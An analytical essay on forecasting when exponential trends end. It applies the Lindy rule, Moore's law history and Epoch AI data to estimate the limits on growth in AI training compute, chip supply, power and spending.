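The name comes from Lindy's, a New York delicatessen that features in a 1964 anecdote about the careers of comedians. Suppose a trend has lasted $T$ years and we know nothing else about it. The astrophysicist Richard Gott's argument, which Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, sets out along with several others, is that the present is then equally likely to be any moment in the trend's life. The share of its life that has already passed is therefore equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. If the trend lasts at least $t$ more years, its total life is at least $T + t$, so that share is at most $T/(T + t)$. The probability of this is

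$$P(\text{at least } t \text{ more years}) = \frac{T}{T + t}$$

Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, so $T$ is seven years. The trend then has a 7/9 chance of continuing for at least two more years and a 22% chance of ending sooner.

Setting the formula equal to one half gives $t = T$, so the median remaining life equals the present age. The mean is infinite. To find it, one adds up the probabilities of survival over all future times, and

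$$\int_0^M \frac{T}{T + t}\,dt = T \ln\left(1 + \frac{M}{T}\right)$$

grows without limit as $M$ does. This comes from the tiny chance of an enormously long life, which physics rules out for exponential growth. If some limit is sure to stop a seven-year-old trend within a century, the mean is at most 19 years, while the median is still seven.

Alexander writes that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years, which is correct for the median but not the mean. Ord points out that the median and mean versions of the rule are incompatible. If the mean remaining life always equals the age, the survival probability is $(T/(T + t))^2$, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 40%, compared with 22% under the median version.

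Ord also derives the median version without assuming that the present is a random moment. Suppose the trend has a constant chance per year of ending, but we don't know what it is, and every value from 0 up to some maximum $h$ seems equally likely. Averaging over those values, the probability of surviving for a time $t$ is

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{h}\int_0^h e^{-kt}\,dk = \frac{1 - e^{-ht}}{ht} \approx \frac{1}{ht}$$

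when $ht$ is large. Dividing $S(T + t)$ by $S(T)$ gives $T/(T + t)$ again. Nothing about the trend has become sturdier with age in this derivation. Each year it survives is simply evidence that its chance of ending was low all along.

Gott tested his rule on the 44 Broadway shows running on the day his paper appeared in 1993. By 2016, 42 had closed, all within the 95% ranges he had given. Those ranges are very wide, because the rule puts the remaining life anywhere between 1/39 of the present age and 39 times it. For a seven-year-old trend, that is between nine weeks and 273 years.

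### Objections to the default

The estimate of when growth will slow depends heavily on when the trend began. Alexander admits that 2019 is a somewhat arbitrary starting date, and he also says we should measure a trend's age from its last change. AI progress sped up in 2024, so by that definition the present trend is only about two years old.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | Chance of an end within two years |
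|---|---|---|
| 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests | 14 years | 12.5% |
| 2019, Alexander's date | 7 years | 22% |
| 2024, when progress sped up | 2 years | 50% |

An "end" here means any change in the trend, so it could be another acceleration. The rule gives no separate probability for a slowdown.

The rule also applies only when somebody knows nothing about a trend except its age. Ord stresses that any further knowledge should change the estimate, and human lifespans show how large that change can be. For a 90-year-old, the rule gives a median of 90 more years. Across people of all ages, its estimates are too high exactly as often as they are too low, but most of the individual estimates are useless. A life table is far better. For a trend that depends on factories, power stations and budgets, the closest equivalent is an estimate of how quickly those can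 grow. Alexander agrees that a good model should come first, and offers the rule to people who reject the existing models of AI progress but have none of their own.

Alexander picked cases in which the predicted slowdown came too early, so his examples can't show how common that mistake is. A list of trends that people extended too far could include the doomsday equation for population and the airspeed record after 1976. Even in energy, forecasts err in both directions, since many of the IPCC's scenarios have more wind power in 2050 than Wagenvoort's median forecast. The studies of simulated curves are better evidence of a bias toward predicting slowdowns too early, because the true ceiling is known in advance, but they test fitting programs rather than human judgment.

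People who draw pure exponentials also leave out the one thing certain about the future of the curve, which is that it will bend. They may reply that they only mean to describe the near future, much as a physicist working out where a baseball will land treats gravity as constant. Whether that is good enough depends on how far ahead they look. If a quantity follows a logistic curve and has reached a share $s$ of its ceiling, an exponential forecast $n$ doublings ahead is too high by the fraction

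$$s\,(2^n - 1)$$

When a quantity is at 1% of its ceiling, an exponential forecast three doublings ahead is only 7% too high, but one ten doublings ahead is eleven times the true value. Early data do not reveal $s$, but a forecaster can at least give a range of plausible ceilings and end the exponential forecast before it reaches the lowest of them.

### Recent forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress much more often than they have overestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his own and other people's forecasts with what happened in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts came closer but still expected too little.

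| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
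| When AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts in the table were higher than most people's. Leaders of AI companies were the main group that overestimated progress, though not by much. Events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output so far.

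Other comparisons of forecasts with results are less one-sided. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual result was 40.7%. The median was 12.6 percentage points too low on a test of computer use and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. A 2023 analysis of AI questions by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found that forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus had expected too little progress on benchmarks, but too much growth in computing power and, to a lesser extent, in economic measures.

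Todd's results also come from a single period. If AI in general improves faster than people expect, forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low for the same reason, so a long list of misses is weaker evidence than it looks. The misses also give no indication of how far away the ceiling is.

Todd attributes his errors to having too few data in early 2025 to tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last or slow to the earlier trend. He often put his forecasts about halfway between the two trends, but the faster one continued. He corrected for this by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

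## Earlier forecasts of when computing growth would end

Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore told chip designers in February 2003 that no physical quantity can keep changing exponentially forever (Moore, *Keynote Transcript*, 2003). eWEEK quotes him as telling the engineers that "no exponential is forever" and that their job was "to delay forever". Moore had made the best-known exponential forecast in computing, known as Moore's law. In 1965 he predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years, from about 60 to 60,000, and in 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years.

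Moore also extrapolated the chip industry's growth to an absurd result. When he last plotted its revenue against world GDP, the lines met in 2017, when the industry would have been the entire economy. Chip sales that year were actually about half a percent of world output. The date seems too early even for a simple extrapolation. By his figures, the industry made up about 1% of the US economy and had grown by 14% a year. At that pace, it would not have caught up with a world economy growing by 5% a year until about 2070. He may have been remembering an older plot with a steeper line.

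### The end of faster clocks

Moore also said that processor performance, which had been growing by about 50% a year, showed no sign of slowing, but it slowed sharply within two years. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), single-processor performance grew by a factor of about 100 per decade before 2004 and about 2 per decade afterwards. Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs each second, had nearly stopped rising. Herb Sutter pointed out in Dr. Dobb's in 2005 that the trend before 2003 implied 10 gigahertz (GHz) by then, but Intel's processors ran at 3.4 GHz and the company had just abandoned a 4 GHz chip. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade At The Ceiling* (2014) reports that some people had predicted in 2002 that processors would run at 30 GHz by 2010. A 3.8 GHz Pentium came out in 2004, and a comparable processor ten years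 later ran at 4.0 GHz.

The cause was heat. The power a chip uses to switch its transistors is roughly

$$P \propto N C V^2 f$$

where $N$ is the number of transistors, $C$ the electrical capacitance of each, $V$ the supply voltage and $f$ the clock speed. For decades, each generation of chips shrank the transistor's dimensions to 0.7 of their previous size, which halved its area. Capacitance and voltage fell by the same factor, and designers raised the clock speed by 1/0.7. The power per transistor therefore changed by a factor of $0.7 \times 0.7^2 / 0.7$, or about a half. Twice as many transistors fitted in the same area and produced no more heat than before.

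This worked only while the voltage kept falling. At low voltages, transistors leak too much current when off, so designers could no longer cut the voltage in step with the size. With $V$ constant, the factor becomes $0.7/0.7 = 1$, and a chip with twice as many transistors uses twice the power. Moore had guessed in his talk that the voltage would stop falling at about one volt, which was close to right. He added that he had been wrong about many other supposed limits, and he didn't connect the guess with his remark about performance.

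Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's architecture chief, had made that connection two years earlier. In The Register's *Intel touts Alpha, IBM designs to beat 'hotter than reactor' chips* (2001), he warned that if Intel kept to its current design path, its chips would match the heat of a nuclear reactor by about 2010 and that of the Sun's surface by 2015. Gelsinger concluded that the design path would have to change. Among other remedies, he proposed putting several processors, or cores, on each chip, which the industry did when clock speeds stalled.

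The number of transistors per chip kept growing. It rose from about 125 million in 2004 to 1.4 billion in 2014, according to Semiconductor Engineering's comparison, and SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) gives 336 billion for Nvidia's newest AI processor. From 2004 to 2026, the number doubled every 1.9 years on average. This rate slightly overstates the trend, since Rubin is far bigger and more expensive than a desktop processor and joins two large pieces of silicon.

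Moore's original forecast was about the number of components per chip at which the cost per component is lowest. Constantin reports in *The Transistor Cliff* (2023) that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011. So Moore's law ended in 2004 if it refers to speed, ended in 2011 if it refers to price, and is still going if it refers to the number of transistors.

Moore's record of predicting limits was mixed. He told the 2003 audience that he had once expected lines on chips to get no thinner than one micron, and later a quarter of a micron, but factories were by then producing 90-nanometre chips, with features less than a tenth of a micron wide. He thought another decade of progress was "probably straightforward". In the 2005 article *Moore's Law is dead, says Gordon Moore*, he predicted that the law would last another 10 to 20 years, until transistors approached the size of atoms.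 These two later forecasts were reasonable for the number of transistors.

The National Research Council worried that programmers would not learn to use many cores at once, which would mean "game over" for growth in computing performance. Using many cores remained hard for a lot of ordinary software. Training neural networks turned out to be easy to divide among thousands of small processors, because it consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers.

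### A doubling time of 3.4 months

By 2018 the computing power used for AI was growing much faster than Moore's law. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the training compute of well-known systems, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to the Go program AlphaGo Zero in 2017, and found a 300,000-fold increase. The best fit showed compute doubling every 3.4 months, which is about 11.5-fold growth a year.

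Suppose the largest training run in mid-2018 cost $10 million and prices stayed the same. US output that year was about $20.5 trillion, two million times as much, and two million is almost exactly $2^{21}$. On the trend, a single run would cost as much as the whole country produces after 21 doublings, which take

$$21 \times 3.4 = 71 \text{ months}$$

or about six years, in 2024. Cheaper computing hardly helps. If the amount of compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, the cost of the largest run would still double every 4.0 months, and the date would move by only a year.

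In its post, OpenAI claimed only that the trend could continue for several more years. It accepted that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and that physics would limit their efficiency. But it estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars, against a world hardware budget of a trillion dollars a year. Greg Brockman of OpenAI went further, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the trend to continue for five years.

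Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long the growth in AI compute could remain affordable. He started from a cost of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero and assumed that the price of compute would fall tenfold every 4 to 12 years. He set a spending ceiling of $20 billion for private companies, about what Amazon or Google then spent on research and development in a year. He set the US government's ceiling at $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, roughly the share that went to the Manhattan Project. He also considered a case in which new hardware made compute a thousand times cheaper, on top of the usual decline.

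The last column of this table repeats his calculation with a doubling time of six months.

| Most that one run can cost | Years left at 3.5 months (Carey) | Years left at 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion (company) | 3.7 to 4.6 | 6.4 to 9.4 |
| $200 billion (government) | 4.9 to 6.0 | 8.3 to 12.2 |
| $200 billion, hardware 1,000 times cheaper | 8.2 to 10.2 | 14.1 to 20.7 |

Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years, until between early 2022 and 2028, and stressed that growth might slow sooner. His budget ceiling for companies now looks low, since the largest ones spend several times $20 billion a year on data centres, but a ceiling ten times higher would have extended the trend by only 1.1 to 1.4 years.

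### Lohn and Musser's limits

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, returned to the question for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They measured compute in petaFLOPS-days, each a day's work for a machine that performs $10^{15}$ operations a second, and priced one at $450 on Google's AI chips. That was deliberately cheap, because it assumed the chips always ran at full speed. It puts the training of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 at $1.65 million, when $4.6 million was probably nearer the truth. At constant prices, the cost of the largest run on the 3.4-month trend would pass some well-known sums on these dates:

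| Comparison | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, for research on fusion | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Finding the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo programme, as a share of today's economy | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | All of it | June 2026 |

The last date would move to November 2026 if the compute a dollar buys doubled every four years, and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years. Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two or three years at the latest, and said it might have broken already.

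Lohn and Musser calculated a slightly earlier date from the supply of chips. They estimated that 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year and that each lasted three years. If the trend had continued, a single training run would have needed every chip in every data centre for three years by December 2025. The figure of 35 million was rough. They multiplied the number of chips Nvidia sold by the data-centre share of its revenue, which overestimates the number of data-centre chips because they cost more than gaming chips. But even a tenfold error would have moved the date by only a year.

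The remaining limit Lohn and Musser described was the difficulty of coordinating many chips, and they did not say when it would take effect. The largest models no longer fitted on one chip. Each copy of Megatron-Turing, which had 530 billion parameters, was spread over 280 chips that had to keep exchanging results. Lohn and Musser called this traffic arguably the main obstacle to larger models, and cited experts who doubted that developers could spread the work over many more chips. Developers have since done so, and by late 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI was training on a cluster of 100,000 chips. Lohn and Musser set no limit based on energy, which they mentioned only in an endnote about carbon emissions.

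### Slower growth, but no stop

The 3.4-month trend had probably ended before Lohn and Musser wrote. AlphaGo Zero used about 1,860 petaFLOPS-days in 2017, and GPT-3 used 3,640 in 2020, only twice as many after two and a half years. On the trend line, GPT-3 would have used 20,000. Both GPT-3 figures come from Lohn and Musser, and they seem inconsistent with the pair's statement that the doubling time held more or less without interruption until that model. A 2021 post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, argued that the trend had stopped around when OpenAI published it.

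A likely reason is that much of the earlier growth could happen only once. AlexNet's developers had used two gaming chips for less than a week. OpenAI attributed most of the increase since then to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Going from two chips to thousands was much easier because thousands were already on sale. The choice of data may also have made the trend line too steep, because the last point was AlphaGo Zero, which used an exceptional amount of computing for its time.

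After GPT-3, growth resumed at a slower rate. Constantin cites outside estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 60 to 150 times as much compute as GPT-3, a doubling every 4.6 to 5.7 months. Had the old trend continued, GPT-4 would have needed some 35 to 85 times more compute than it used. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (2024), from the think tank CNAS, reports a 350-million-fold increase over 13 years, or an average doubling time of 5.5 months. CSET's later brief, *Summary of Scaling AI*, also describes training compute as still growing, but more slowly.

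The growth rate assumed by Carey and by Lohn and Musser was therefore the premise that failed, as their arguments said it must. If compute starts at GPT-3's actual level and doubles every six months, Lohn and Musser's method gives 2032 instead of 2026 as the year a training run would cost the whole US GDP.

They misjudged what would follow. They suggested that GPT-4 had been slow to arrive because OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 for particular products, and they expected progress to depend more on better algorithms and specialised uses than on scale. OpenAI released GPT-4 fourteen months later. Ben Garfinkel had drawn a similar conclusion in 2018. According to *On AI and Compute*, he argued that progress could not continue at its recent pace if it had needed such huge increases in compute.

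This inference assumes that AI progresses at the same rate as compute grows, but algorithms also improve. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute required to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. If that rate applied to AI in general, better algorithms multiplied the value of compute by about 1.7 a year. The combined growth would be about 19-fold a year on the 3.4-month trend, and under 8-fold at a doubling time of 5.5 months. That is a large slowdown, yet AI progress sped up in 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before they answer.

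Constantin's own proposed limit was memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips can fetch data. Chips spend much of their time fetching data, and bandwidth had grown only 30-fold in 20 years while arithmetic had become 90,000 times faster. She calculated that if bandwidth kept to that pace and developers did not accept much longer training runs, training compute could grow only threefold by 2030 and 17-fold by 2040, a world that "looks like getting GPT-5 in 2040". OpenAI released a model called GPT-5 in August 2025, though the name alone doesn't show how much compute went into it. The calculation's weak point was its assumption that bandwidth had to improve on each chip. A company that buys twice as many chips also gets twice as much memory bandwidth, provided it can divide the work among them. Constantin presented this as one scenario among several and listed ways around it, including stacked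 memory and algorithms that fetch data less often.

### Hartmann's ceiling near human knowledge

Carey, like Lohn and Musser, put limits on a quantity that could be counted, whereas *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* (Hartmann, 2023) applied the argument to AI's abilities. Christoph Hartmann, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, assumed that the growth would end and predicted that AI's curve would flatten when AI reached the level of human knowledge, "give or take a magnitude".

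He gave five reasons. Moore's law was ending, so computing power would soon stop growing quickly. Algorithms improve most at first, as sorting methods did between 1956 and 1959. Developers had perhaps already used 10% of all books and web pages, and the other 90% would add little because steady improvement takes exponentially growing amounts of data. Knowledge beyond that has to come from experiments, which are slow, and simulations cannot replace them. Finally, much of the world is as unpredictable as the weather, so even a far more intelligent system could not plan far ahead.

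The first of these had already failed as a limit on training compute, which was growing mainly because companies bought more chips. Commenters criticized the second, arguing that more efficient ways of learning must exist because people learn from far less text than language models do. Hartmann agreed that it was his weakest, but replied that evolution may have done part of the brain's training in advance.

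Data was a more serious constraint, but in some fields developers found a way around it. A model can attempt a mathematical problem or a programming task thousands of times while a computer checks the answers, and developers can train it on the successes without any new human text. Hartmann knew this worked for Go and chess, where a program can play millions of games against itself, but he thought of these games as closed worlds, unlike the real one. The method also turned out to work for mathematics. According to Todd, AI solved a famous open mathematical problem in September 2026, nearly three decades sooner than AI researchers had forecast.

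The solution was new knowledge, so AI's progress in mathematics did not stop once it had learned everything people had written. It is less clear whether the solution exceeds Hartmann's ceiling. Knowledge has no unit, so nobody can tell what ten times the human level would be. He also described the limit as a very intelligent person who remembers everything humanity knows, and such a person might have solved the same problem. His point about experiments still holds where a computer cannot check the answer. A new drug, for example, has to go through trials in patients however quickly AI designs it. He was also arguing mainly against the idea that AI could overpower humanity almost overnight, which a mathematical proof does not test.

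### How early the trends broke

Chip revenue never caught up with world GDP, no processor became as hot as the Sun, and no training run had cost as much as US GDP by June 2026. People who used these arguments to reject a particular growth rate were right. The trends also broke well before they would have led to absurd results. Intel gave up on its 4 GHz chip about six years before the date Gelsinger gave for chips reaching the power density of a nuclear reactor. The 3.4-month doubling in training compute had ended by 2020, when GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted, although the US economy could have paid for several more years of growth at that rate.

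Hartmann wrote that exponential growth can continue only if nothing constrains it, so a single constraint is enough to end it. This shows that the growth must end, but not how high it can go first. One commenter agreed that AI's progress would follow an S-curve but expected it to level off far above human ability, because human brains are limited by neurons that fire at most about a hundred times a second and by having to fit through the birth canal.

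## What the growth of AI training compute would have to overtake

The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, that training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing more slowly, at 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months. Training runs use part of this supply, so their compute cannot grow faster than it forever.

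The fivefold yearly rate is an average over several years, and Epoch AI gives it a 90% range of four to six. No public data show whether the rate held in 2026. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, looked at 27 closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private, and found no estimate of training compute for 19 of them, including every one released in 2026. The largest training run with a public estimate is the one for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP.

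### Three sources of growth

The compute in a training run is

$$C = N \times s \times u \times T$$

where $N$ is the number of chips, $s$ the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, $u$ the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, and $T$ the length of the run in seconds. If several factors grow at once, their yearly multiples multiply. Epoch AI attributes the growth to more chips, better chips and longer runs. Runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year, which leaves 5/1.4, or 3.6, for the chips. More chips have contributed the most since 2018, according to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned.

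Growth in training compute can also be split into growth in spending and growth in performance per dollar. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying these gives 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured growth. If spending stopped rising, compute would grow only about 1.5-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold if training runs stopped getting longer.

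Each factor has its own limit. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 chip is about 200 times as fast as its P100 from 2016 and costs 5.5 times as much after inflation. *AI in 2030* cites a theoretical analysis that leaves room for at least another 50-fold improvement in hardware, which would take about ten years at 1.49-fold a year. The number of chips depends on factories, and the scarcest inputs can change. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, rather than the processors themselves.

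### A part cannot outgrow its whole

By the end of 2025, companies had bought AI chips with the combined capacity of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one H100 chip. An H100 can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second. If the chips run at 35% of their peak speed, all of them together can perform

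$$15 \times 10^6 \times 10^{15} \times 0.35 \times 3.16 \times 10^7 \approx 1.7 \times 10^{29}$$

The total AI computing available in a year is about 330 times what Grok 4's training took. If the largest training run grows fivefold a year and the total grows 2.5-fold, the run's share of the total doubles every year. It reaches 100% after $\log_2 330$, or 8.4 years, in about 2034. By then, either training runs must grow more slowly or chip production must grow faster.

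This is the earlier formula for the time left before a ceiling, adapted to a ceiling that also rises. With a run of size $R$, a total of size $W$ and yearly multiples $g_R$ and $g_W$,

$$t = \frac{\ln(W/R)}{\ln g_R - \ln g_W}$$

The table shows how the answer changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Headroom | Growth of run | Growth of total | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 330 | 5 | 2.5 | 8.4 |
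| 20 million H100-equivalents | 440 | 5 | 2.5 | 8.8 |
| Run can last only three months | 83 | 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| Run already uses 2.5% of chips | 40 | 5 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| Faster growth of runs | 330 | 6 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Slower growth of runs | 330 | 4 | 2.5 | 12.3 |
| Faster growth of the total | 330 | 5 | 3 | 11.4 |
| Slower runs and faster total | 330 | 4 | 3 | 20.2 |

*AI in 2030* estimates that one leading run occupies 2.5% of the world's chips while it lasts. That is about eight times 1/330, mainly because a run takes months instead of a year and because there were fewer chips when xAI trained Grok 4. Using one share instead of the other moves the date by only three years. Small changes in the two growth rates can more than double the time left, because the formula divides by the difference between them.

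Another uncertainty is what counts as an operation. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their speed with 8-bit numbers, which is about twice the 16-bit speed in the calculation above. If developers do all their training with 8-bit numbers, the total doubles, which adds one year.

The total could also grow threefold a year for a while, as the stock of chips did in 2025. But the stock is made up of past sales, so if sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, its growth must eventually slow to that rate.

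The test can rule out some published extrapolations. Sharma gives three scenarios in which the largest training run of 2035 takes about $10^{31.4}$, $10^{32.1}$ or $10^{35.5}$ FLOP. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, all its chips together could perform about $1.6 \times 10^{33}$ FLOP in 2035. The two lower scenarios would need 1.6% and 8% of that, but the highest would need 200 times as much. That run would be possible only if capacity grew more than fourfold a year for ten years and every chip then spent a whole year training one model.

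### One developer's share

No developer has all the chips, so any one company would reach its limit much sooner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. If OpenAI had used all its chips to train one model for three months, they could have performed about $4.8 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, ten times as much as Grok 4 took. If training runs grew fivefold a year and OpenAI's capacity grew 2.5-fold, the runs would catch up with that capacity in a little over three years.

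OpenAI has expanded much faster than that. Its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW two years later. Because its chips also improved, its computing power roughly quadrupled each year. If that continued, the headroom would last ten years. But OpenAI can only grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and that share cannot keep rising indefinitely.

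Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how soon the world's total AI computing capacity could limit the growth of frontier labs. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably had 15% to 20% of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. If they start with 20% and quadruple their capacity each year while the world's capacity triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five. After that, they could grow no faster than the total.

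A developer also needs most of its chips for work other than final training runs. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference (running finished models for users) and research and development. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. OpenAI could therefore make its largest run several times bigger by moving chips from other uses, but it could do this only once.

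Training may also have to compete with users for chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold a year. The demand figure is very uncertain because it relies on proxies such as the number of tokens Google processes.

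*AI in 2030* explains why inference need not take computing away from training. A better-trained model can often give equally good answers with less computing per answer, and so far, increasing training compute tenfold has cut the inference compute needed by about a factor of ten. A company that uses 100 units of computing on inference and 1 on training could then get the same results with 10 units of each, for a total of 20 instead of 101. So even a developer that only wants to minimize its total computing has a reason to keep its training runs large.

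### How long a run can last

A training run can in principle continue for years, but a developer that starts later can use better chips and better algorithms. Suppose a model has to be ready on a fixed date, and that technology available at the start of a run improves at a continuous rate $g$. A run of length $L$ must start $L$ years before the date, so its effective compute is proportional to

$$L e^{-gL}$$

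The first factor increases with the length of the run, and the second is the penalty for using older technology. Setting the derivative to zero gives $L = 1/g$. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and hardware 1.35 times as cost-effective. Then $g = \ln 3 + \ln 1.35 = 1.40$, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If algorithms only doubled in efficiency each year, the best length would be about a year.

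If the trend since 2020 continued, training runs would reach this length in May 2027, with a 90% range from August 2025 to September 2029. The limit could be shorter if budgets are growing, because developers then gain more by waiting to start. If the money available at the start of a run rises 2.5-fold a year, the same formula gives a limit of about five months. Epoch AI leaves budget growth out of its main estimate because developers can add newly bought chips to a run that has already begun.

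Training runs may have already stopped getting longer. *AI in 2030* cites reports that the largest runs have settled at around two months, far below the economic limit. A developer could still extend a run from two months to 8.6, but this one-time increase would add only as much compute as 11 months of fivefold yearly growth.

Epoch AI estimates that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Without that third, fivefold growth would fall to 2.9-fold. The calculation from the yearly rates gave 3.6-fold, which would still be faster than chip production grows. At 3.6-fold, the largest run would need all the world's chips after 16 years instead of 8.4, so reaching the limit on run length early would postpone the other limits.

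### The largest site and its electricity

The largest known AI data centre is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. In three months at 35% of peak speed, it could perform about $4.1 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP, or eight times Grok 4's training compute. If training compute grew fivefold a year from July 2025, it would reach 8.5 times Grok 4's by November 2026. The hardware for a training run close to that trend therefore exists, though it may not have been used for one.

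Epoch AI lists Meta's Hyperion as the largest site planned for January 2028, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents. A training run that kept up with the trend would by then need about $2.8 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, which would take the whole site eight months. Developers can avoid the limit of a single site by spreading a run over several data centres, as Google did for Gemini Ultra.

A training run that uses several sites still needs electricity. The largest runs' power draw has grown 2.1-fold a year, more slowly than their compute, because chips have become more efficient and runs have become longer. The first Colossus needed about 0.3 GW. At that growth rate, a run would need 10 GW by about 2030, less than five years later.

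Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, a research organisation for the power industry, estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW. The United States uses about 490 GW of electricity on average. A national grid could supply even the top of the range, but few power plants in the world generate 10 GW, and sending that much to one place would be very difficult. Spreading a run across several sites makes this easier, as does using off-grid gas generators or solar panels with batteries.

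The largest training run cannot use more electricity than all of AI, but this limit gives little guidance. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw over 10 GW, or about 20 GW with servers, cooling and other equipment, which is 67 times the power of the first Colossus. *AI in 2030* cites projections that AI's total power use will grow between 1.5-fold and twofold a year, compared with 2.1-fold for the largest run. Starting from that 67-fold gap, the largest run would need all of AI's electricity after 12 years if the total grows at the lower rate, and after 86 years at the higher one.

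The recent pace of construction gives a more useful estimate. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The largest sites now have about 1 GW, so at that pace the record would reach 4 GW in 20 months and 16 GW in 40, early in 2030. Although the projected power needs are extreme, companies wouldn't have to build faster than they have recently to meet them.

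### What the spending would overtake

A single training run still costs little compared with the revenue of the companies that pay for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, estimates the computing cost of the largest runs at about \$500 million and projects that the next generation will cost \$1 billion to \$10 billion. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of \$100 billion a year. If the cost of a run keeps growing 3.5-fold a year and revenue threefold, it would take more than 30 years for one run to cost as much as the two companies' combined annual revenue.

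The total computing bill is much closer to the limit. Anthropic's computing and related infrastructure cost almost \$10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with \$433 million in all of 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that this cost is growing fourfold a year. OpenAI planned to spend about \$50 billion in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Together, the two companies' computing costs roughly \$90 billion a year, nearly as much as they were earning in July.

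World output is a harder ceiling. The next table assumes that it is \$120 trillion and grows by 5% a year in money terms.

| Spending | Yearly amount | Yearly growth | Years to 1% of world output | Years to 10% | Years to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run, computing cost | $0.5 billion | 3.5-fold | 6.5 | 8.4 | 10.3 |
| Anthropic, all compute | $40 billion | 4-fold | 2.5 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
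| All AI capital spending | $1 trillion | 1.7-fold | 0.4 | 5.2 | 9.9 |

The cost of a training run is a total, not a yearly flow, but the comparison is the same as in the older forecasts. If this growth continued, Anthropic's computing bill would equal world output by late 2032. The growth must slow before then, probably well before, since even 10% of world output would be an extraordinary amount for one company to spend.

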